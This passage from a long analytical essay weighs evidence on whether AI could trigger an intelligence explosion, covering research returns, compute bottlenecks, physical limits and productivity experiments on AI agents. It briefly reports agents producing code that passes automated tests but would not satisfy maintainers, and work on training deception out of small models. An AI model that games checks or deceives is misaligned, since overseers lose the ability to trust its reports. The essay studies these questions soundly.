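Efficiency also has two meanings that matter for the loop. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, which is how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, which is how little computing power a trained model needs to do its work. GovAI cites a study in which the price of inference at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, although some of that came from better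 chips. Nobody knows whether r is similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

Most estimates of r ignore improvements that developers make after pre-training, including better software for using tools. If those gains are large, the true value of r is higher than estimated.

### Researchers and chips grew together

Measuring research effort is no easier. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in each subfield. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, but a broader count would include many who contributed nothing. The choice matters most in a young field, where the number of specialists starts near zero and so grows very fast in percentage terms.

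Economists have long had this trouble. When Nicholas Bloom and colleagues collected cases for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they wanted to include the falling price of light, for which good data exist. They gave up because research on generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other technologies had lowered the price, and they couldn't construct a series that covered all of that research.

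The bigger problem with estimates for AI is that companies acquired chips and researchers at the same time. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Researchers need chips for experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The final training of its models used about 10%. An estimate based on headcount alone overstates the researchers' contribution, because it attributes to them discoveries that depended on more experiments.

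A calculation with round numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and their computing power triples. If researchers are the only input counted, r is 1.58. Cunningham and colleagues would instead average the growth of all inputs, weighted by how much companies spend on each. If salaries are a third of spending and computing power is the rest, research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.96 a year and r falls to 1.14.

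In a software-only explosion, however, computing power stays constant and only labour grows. On these weights, 1% more labour adds a third of a percent to research effort, so the returns to labour alone are 1.14 ÷ 3, or 0.38. The same historical data therefore predict an explosion if all past progress is credited to labour, but a slowdown if some of it is credited to computing power.

The weights are debatable too. They depend on the assumption that companies spend each dollar where it helps research most, and they may change once AI labour is abundant. If plentiful researchers needed fewer experiments, the true figure would be higher than 0.38. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this possibility using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

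### From human researchers to AI ones

All these estimates come from human research, and applying them to AI requires assuming that a unit of AI effort has the same effect as a unit of human effort. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly by combining people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one quantity. Without it, they couldn't use historical data.

The number of researchers would also be outside the range of past experience. The leading companies employ thousands, but GovAI estimates that one company could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. It divides OpenAI's capacity, about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, by the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI system produces on a task that takes a person a working day.

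A thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast with λ = 1.40, but about 16 times as fast with GATE's λ of 0.4. GovAI's own calculation avoids this jump because it starts from today's pace, but the example shows that an exponent estimated on modest growth is of little use for predicting the effect of a change this large. GovAI notes that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available.

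Even a correct estimate of past r might not hold in the future. GovAI accepts that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for this with a quantity called frontier hardness, which measures how much harder further improvement becomes as capability rises. In its model, the loop could weaken even as AI became more useful to researchers, if the remaining problems got harder faster than AI's usefulness grew.

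Cunningham and colleagues describe how the feedback loop could weaken long before AI came near any general limit. Suppose developing a model takes two processes, each of which uses one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times more efficient reduces the total from 2 units to 1.01, which nearly doubles overall efficiency. Further improvements to the same process can add little. They call this a growth spurt. During a growth spurt, researchers could correctly measure an r above 1 shortly before progress stalled.

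### Is the loop strong enough today?

GovAI's r applies to a company that has automated all its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's loop could sustain an acceleration without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

They divide the loop into three steps:

1. More efficient algorithms make models more capable.
2. More capable models add to research effort.
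3. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms.

Each step has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The loop sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

For the first step, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index. Across past models, scores rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. For the third step, they use the estimate r = 1. They have almost no data on the second step, so they calculate how strong it would need to be and find that each point on the index must add at least 15% to research effort.

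To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Even this figure, which they think is very likely an overestimate, is below 15%.

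With these numbers, each trip round the loop has less effect than the last. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by 48%. With r = 1, this eventually raises efficiency by another 48%. The next trip adds 25%, the one after that 13%, and so on. In total, the original doubling leads to a roughly fivefold gain, which is large but not an explosion. If each point raised research effort by just over 15%, every doubling of efficiency would cause another doubling.

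The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be getting stronger. Suppose AI doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last 4 points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. So the loop may be strong enough now, even though the calculation shows it was too weak on average over this period. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

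Their calculation also leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. They expect this loop to be slower, but including it would make the total feedback stronger.

### Why the answers differ

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but they calculate that less than doubling the loop's strength would be enough.

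The difference depends mainly on how much research effort rises when software becomes more efficient. In the table, the strength of the loop is r multiplied by that response, and the loop sustains itself when its strength is above 1. The last two rows vary the inputs to the model by Cunningham and colleagues.

| Assumption | r | Rise in research effort per 1% gain in efficiency | Strength of loop |
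|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all the research (GovAI) | 1.39 | 1% | 1.39 |
| AI makes all of today's research four times as productive (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 0.56% | 0.56 |
| AI makes only the human third of research four times as productive | 1 | 0.19% | 0.19 |
| A tenth of research spending goes on running AI | 1 | 0.10–0.20% | 0.10–0.20 |

The third row corrects for AI making people more productive without supplying more chips. If salaries are a third of research costs, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues mention this problem but don't adjust their 9% for it.

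The fourth row uses another method from the same paper, one that doesn't rely on surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one point on the capabilities index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. A 1% gain in efficiency is then worth about 1% to 2% more AI workers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on how much of the research AI does. As a measure of that, the paper uses the share of research spending that goes on running AI, which no company publishes. If the share is a tenth, the loop has to be 5 to 10 times stronger, the same range as Naam's.

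The main disagreement is therefore about how much of the research AI does, not about r. Replacing the 1 in the second row with GovAI's 1.39 would raise the strength of the loop only to 0.78, which is still below the threshold. Full automation would raise the response to 1% even with r = 1, putting the loop exactly at the threshold. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, GovAI accepts that today's loop is too weak but expects the gap to keep narrowing.

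This limits what Naam's figure can show. He begins by asking whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to a runaway, but his figure is for a partly automated loop. A loop that is ten times too weak when AI accounts for a tenth of research might reach the threshold when AI accounts for all of it. But GovAI's 1% response is assumed rather than measured, and it would be too high if AI researchers had to wait for the same limited number of chips. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

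Figures on how much companies use AI are a poor substitute for these data. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. Li and colleagues point out that this figure is not an estimate of research effort or of r, since an agent can run all day without discovering anything.

The share of research spending used to run AI would be more informative. If r = 1 and a point on the index is worth 30% more AI workers, the loop in the fourth row would become self-sustaining when that share reached about half. If a point is worth only 15% more, the loop would fall just short even at a share of 100%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10%, which would fit Naam's estimate, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would put the loop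 near the threshold.

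## Which limits can be worked out in advance?

People can sometimes calculate the limits of an event they can't predict. Someone who sees a car leave town with a full tank may not know where it is going, but can work out that it won't get much further than 800 kilometres without refuelling. An intelligence explosion would also have limits, set by physics, the supply of chips and electricity, and the need for experiments and data. The firmest limits are so distant that an explosion could continue for a long time before reaching them. The nearer limits matter more, but most are harder to estimate.

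### Physics

Hutter distinguishes two ways in which computing power can grow. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, until they are as efficient as physics allows. In an outward explosion, computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter, until they have used all the matter within reach.

The physical limit on computing power per kilogram is extremely high. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^15, so computing power per kilogram could double nearly 120 times before reaching this limit. That would take more than two centuries at one doubling every two years, or about ten years at one doubling a month.

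The speed of light limits how fast computers can spread from Earth. They can't fill more than a sphere whose radius grows at that speed, and its volume grows with the cube of time, so doubling the time makes the maximum volume eight times as large. Exponential growth in the space they occupy would eventually exceed this limit.

These calculations rule out infinite growth, but not an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. Hutter notes that turning the whole planet into the best possible computer would still be close to a singularity for practical purposes. He also accepts that engineering problems might stop growth much earlier, with a result no more dramatic than the Industrial Revolution.

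Some physical limits are closer than Lloyd's. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. A current AI chip uses very roughly 10^−12 joules per operation, over a hundred million times as much. But each operation erases many bits, and today's kind of chip would stop improving well before it reached this minimum. The achievable improvement is therefore much smaller than that ratio, and its size depends on engineering as well as physics.

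### Chips, electricity and training time

Industrial limits are easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. With GovAI's exponents, software efficiency would become infinite in 17 months, and at its current rate the chip stock would grow about fivefold in that time. AI might speed up chip production, but Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories, manufacturing equipment and energy. These are unlikely to all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Forecasters can therefore estimate fairly well how many chips would be available in the first months of an explosion.

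Electricity is similar. A million chips that draw a kilowatt each need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and no company can get that at short notice. Local opposition can cause further delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

Industrial limits can also show when a trend must end. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training run now used 2% of the stock and both trends continued, the largest run would need the entire stock in roughly 9 to 20 years. Training compute would have to grow more slowly by then, and probably sooner, because companies also need chips to serve their customers.

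A training run can take three months, which also limits how quickly new models arrive, but this limit applies only to runs that use a given amount of computation. If software became ten times as efficient, a company could train an equally good model on the same chips in about nine days, or keep the run at three months and get a better model. The minimum time between generations therefore depends partly on how much improvement the company wants from each one.

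### Can researchers replace computing power?

If the number of chips is nearly fixed for months, an intelligence explosion during that time has to come from using them better. AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If extra researchers can't make up for limited computing power, compute becomes a bottleneck.

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Here, σ is roughly the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. When σ is above 1, each input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, a large surplus of one is of little use without more of the other, as with cooks and ovens.

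The usual formula, with equal weight on both inputs, is:

E = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here E is research effort, C is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labour, each scaled to equal 1 today. Suppose a company automates its research, so labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and E = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98. Multiplying labour by 100 therefore less than doubles research effort, and no amount of labour could raise E above 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and E = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25. In this case, more labour would keep raising research effort without limit.

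| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

A single jump in research effort is not an explosion, so Whitfill and Wu put this formula inside the idea production function. They hold computing power constant and let AI labour grow with software efficiency. In the notation used earlier, where λ measures the effect of extra research effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find, an explosion then requires:

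- **σ above 1:** λ greater than β, the same as r above 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** λ multiplied by labour's weight in the formula greater than β.
- **σ below 1:** β below zero, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Whitfill and Wu find the condition for σ below 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed team of humans could cause an explosion without AI. When σ is exactly 1, GovAI's values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 lead to an explosion only if labour has more than 72% of the weight, but Ho and Whitfill give it only about a third.

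### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per researcher. On this evidence, σ is 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

Models had grown enormously, and perhaps only experiments close in size to the latest models are informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their analysis, counting these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. With this one change, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

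An invented example shows how the same history can give such different values of σ. Suppose wages stay constant, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and companies use 380 times as much of it per researcher. Then σ for computing power is 2.58, because 10^2.58 is about 380. Now suppose a near-frontier experiment also needs a thousand times as much computing power. Each experiment then costs a hundred times as much, and the number of experiments per researcher falls by 62%. That drop is small relative to a hundredfold price rise, so σ for experiments is only about 0.2.

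Neither estimate is reliable. The near-frontier estimate depends on how the ratio of research to training computing power changed, but Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They admit that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold, when they calculated chip prices differently, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

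Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for the substitution between research tasks described earlier. In his model, learning the true value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. This is little evidence about the compute bottleneck, because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Arguments against a compute bottleneck

Epoch AI borrowed a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, where it was estimated for labour and capital, and argued that a value this low would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that progress at this value could become at most about six times as fast. Forethought rounds ρ, so its figure differs from the five in the table. Other economic estimates imply maximum speed-ups of between 2 and 100 times.

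Forethought raises the strong objection that these estimates come from data in which labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. The formula also treats labour and computing power symmetrically, so with σ at 0.7, unlimited computing power could make research at most five times as fast. It is hard to believe that AI researchers working with pencil and paper would gain so little from modern chips.

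Forethought also argues that the quality of researchers matters, not just their number. It reports a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. This is only a guess by a few people, but manufacturing data can't settle the question either, because they record increases in the number of workers, not in their ability.

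A less convincing argument is that a huge number of AI systems working as researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads. Forethought admits that this isn't practical. These systems run on chips, so they would use far more computing power than they saved.

The most important objection is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* includes this in its growth equation, where better ideas make both researchers and computing power more effective. If both improve at the same rate, σ no longer matters, because doubling C and L doubles E whatever its value. An explosion then again requires only that r is above 1.

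The main disagreement is therefore about which experiments researchers need. If small experiments are enough, better software eases the bottleneck by letting researchers run more of them. If experiments have to match the latest models, the number researchers can run stays roughly fixed, because those models grow more capable as software improves.

Forethought offers some evidence against the need for near-frontier experiments. For ten years, training runs have grown faster than the world's computing power, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. Yet software progress hasn't slowed. If σ were close to zero for these experiments, progress should have slowed no matter how many researchers companies hired.

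Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10–40% chance that the effective computing power for training, which counts efficiency gains as well as chips, could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. By Forethought's formula, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1, yet it claims that the exact value within this range makes little difference early on.

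### Efficiency and data

Nobody knows how efficient AI software can become, though some of its parts have obvious limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. A kernel that already uses 50% of the chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. But they report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, so anyone who had said in 2019 that only a hundredfold improvement remained would have been wrong.

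The human brain gives a rough minimum for how much more efficient AI training could become. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, or about 10^24 to 10^25 in thirty years. By public estimates, the largest AI training runs have used more than 10^26 operations. If a brain can learn to do research with so much less computation, AI training should be able to become at least ten to a hundred times as efficient. The comparison gives no maximum, and it is weak evidence even for the minimum, because part of the brain's learning happened through evolution and estimates of its computing power are very uncertain.

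Limits on what AI can learn without new data from the world are even less certain. A chess program can produce unlimited training data by playing against itself because its programmers know the rules exactly. No one has a comparably accurate simulation of how a new drug affects patients over five years, and a trial to measure those effects would take five years no matter how fast the AI runs.

A shortage of real-world data might not stop the feedback loop itself, because much AI research takes place inside computers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at work that depends on real-world evidence. An explosion in narrow capabilities would then have modest effects elsewhere, unless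 it led to ways to learn from much less data.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that advocates have given no good reason to expect growth to overcome such limits. He first points to diminishing returns in research, which he compares to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He expects AI researchers to face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problems, not from who works on them.

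He is right that ideas get harder to find, and growth models include β for this reason. But the chip example supports his conclusion less than it seems. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-millionfold over the same period. In the idea production function with λ = 1, an 18-fold fall in productivity over that improvement gives a β of about 0.19 and an r of about 5. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to transistor counts, the equation would have predicted an explosion. The record of drug research looks much worse, and software might resemble either.

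Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can become faster and the rest can't, the algorithm can run at most ten times as fast. If the same were true of AI research, growth could never become infinite. But a tenfold acceleration would still count as an intelligence explosion by the common definition.

His physical constraints mainly concern hardware. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes them overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect chips to improve more slowly, but weaker reasons to doubt a software explosion, which by definition uses existing chips.

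Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips has grown 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

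This result comes partly from the choice of scale, since the study measured chess and Go in Elo points, which are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is one candidate. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes about half of its growth to extra computing power. On these figures, doubling the computing power used in training lengthens the time horizon by very roughly 60%. The gain is less than proportional, but each doubling multiplies the time horizon instead of adding a fixed amount to it.

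Linear improvement wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the feedback loop can sustain itself even though capability rises by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency.

Thorstad is more convincing when he examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers claims that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and he supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He says Turing was only slightly more able, yet Turing could design a computer while the average human could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing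 machines.

Thorstad raises a similar objection against Bostrom, who suggests that the first software copy of a human brain would be easy to improve. He agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue as far as superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that returns might soon diminish.

Thorstad says his reasons for doubting an explosion don't make one physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The weaker word fits his argument better, because he shows that advocates haven't established high returns but doesn't calculate a level at which growth must stop.

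### Where a limit takes effect

Sceptics often mention a limit without saying how far growth could go before reaching it. Thorstad says one bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, but a bottleneck that allowed a hundredfold acceleration would halt it only after the world had changed enormously. Similarly, nothing grows forever, but that doesn't show whether AI will level off at twice its present ability or a million times.

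Advocates make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a limit because it hasn't slowed progress yet. If research labour and computing power both triple every year, research effort also triples, whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Even a severe compute bottleneck would therefore not show up in the data until a company greatly increased its research labour without adding chips, as it would by fully automating research.

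Forethought's argument about near-frontier experiments is better than most because it concerns an input that became scarcer. Sceptics could also improve their case by stating a maximum, such as "with constant computing power, no amount of AI labour can speed up software progress more than fivefold". Researchers could begin to test that claim by giving some teams more labour than others but the same number of chips.

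## Which experiments can stand in for the event?

Nobody can stage an intelligence explosion, but researchers can test separate links in the chain of causes that would produce one.

| Link | How to test it |
|---|---|
| AI helps people finish research tasks sooner. | Let chance decide who works with AI. |
| Faster people make the whole organisation faster. | Compare organisations that adopted AI at different times. |
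| AI can do research without people. | Give AI agents a research question and grade the answer. |
| More research labour brings progress without more chips. | Give similar teams different amounts of labour and computing power. |
| Each new AI is a better researcher than the last. | Let several generations of AI help build their successors. |

Success at one link doesn't guarantee success at the next. Programmers might finish every task in half the time without their company producing new models any sooner, because everyone is waiting for experiments to run. So far, nearly all the experiments concern the first three links.

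### Does AI make programmers faster?

In the best-known experiment on this question, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

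This trial was better designed than most. Some earlier trials had used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server. Others had counted lines of code, which AI can inflate without getting more done. Here the developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

The result was still limited to 16 people who knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is out of date as a measure of current AI. The more lasting finding is that the developers misjudged the effect by a factor of about 1.5. In a survey by METR (2026), the organisation's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, possibly because they knew about this error.

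*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

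Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, at least not for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the trial required to be done without AI.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to two hours each, so it saves 40% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of only 23%.

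For this reason, METR (2026) considers its new estimate a likely lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts the overall speed-up of 6% for selection and gets 20%, using values deliberately chosen to favour high speed-ups. The first trial may have had the same problem, since one participant admits in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* to holding back important or daunting tasks.

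METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. Its pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which gives an existing model extra training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

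This is closer to what a growth model needs, because the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much each generation of AI adds to the next. But it is one pilot on one task, and the task was unusually easy to score because a faster program is better. The 1.8-fold speedup counts only active human time, so the whole project might have sped up less.

### From faster programmers to a faster organisation

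Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three larger randomised trials, with 4,867 developers in total, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The assistant only suggested code completions, whereas current agents can write whole programs. The less experienced developers gained the most, so the average may overstate the gain for senior researchers.

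Even a well-run trial of individual developers could miss effects that appear only when a whole organisation changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' output didn't rise to match. The firms that used agents had a bottleneck in code review, where colleagues check new code before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar pattern in another study, in which the amount of code rose greatly but the amount of new software rose less.

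A trial that gives AI to one programmer but not to colleagues would hardly show a review bottleneck, because one faster programmer doesn't overload the reviewers. But Chen and Stratton's evidence is less secure than evidence from a randomised trial, because the firms in their data chose when to adopt AI. They also studied ordinary software production, and an AI company might have a different bottleneck, such as computing power for experiments. Any organisation might also remove a review bottleneck by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

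### Can agents answer an open research question?

In most tests of whether AI can do research by itself, agents try to improve a number that a computer can check. A few developers have instead sent AI-written papers to scientific conferences, but acceptance is weak evidence that an AI can do research. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted.

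Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, propose a third method, the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, then ask the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

In one experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit to pay for the model, and separate credit for experiments. The original authors gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

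The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they gave up the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half their model credit unspent.

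Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. If agents succeeded on 30% of such questions, which was the collaborators' median forecast, they would fail two out of two about half the time. The logs are more informative than the count because the same mistakes appear in both runs. When the team repeated one question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own software, most of the mistakes recurred, although this agent used up its credit in just over two days.

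The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that an intelligence explosion is near. They have published the reviews, and the agents' logs where confidentiality allowed, so that others can check the grading.

The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. The original authors spent far longer than six days on their papers, and a good doctoral student with six days might also have produced a paper that those authors would reject. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the reviewers objected mainly to poor choices, not to a shortage of time or money. That makes the deadline a less likely explanation for the failures, but giving a few human teams the same deadline would be a better test.

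### A result pointing the other way

Anthropic researchers and their colleagues got a much more favourable result on a different kind of problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score from several benchmarks, and tried again.

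The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from human ideas didn't improve their results.

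Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically shifted their scores by two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. A fairer experiment would let human researchers test and revise their ideas too, with the same computing power as the agents.

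Both this experiment and the main shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the opposite results. The most likely explanation is that agents are good at research when they frequently get a reliable score and poor at it when they have to judge for themselves what is worth doing. But the experiments also differed in their software, the number of agents and the standard of success. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same agents the same problem and showing only half of them a score.

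People tend to choose tasks that a computer can score, which may make agents look more capable than they are. According to METR's *Notes*, roughly half of the agent-written code that passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index.

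Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that research that neither humans nor AI can reliably check might look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that nobody notices. We learn little about this danger from success on problems with good benchmarks, because the benchmarks catch many of the mistakes.

How much we can learn about an explosion from these two experiments depends on how much of AI research can be usefully scored. Work on making training faster clearly can be, but there is no usable score for deciding which new approach deserves a year of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. If nearly all of it can be scored, the automated alignment researchers are the better guide, and the shadow evaluations test a skill that hardly matters to the feedback loop.

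### Results that go out of date

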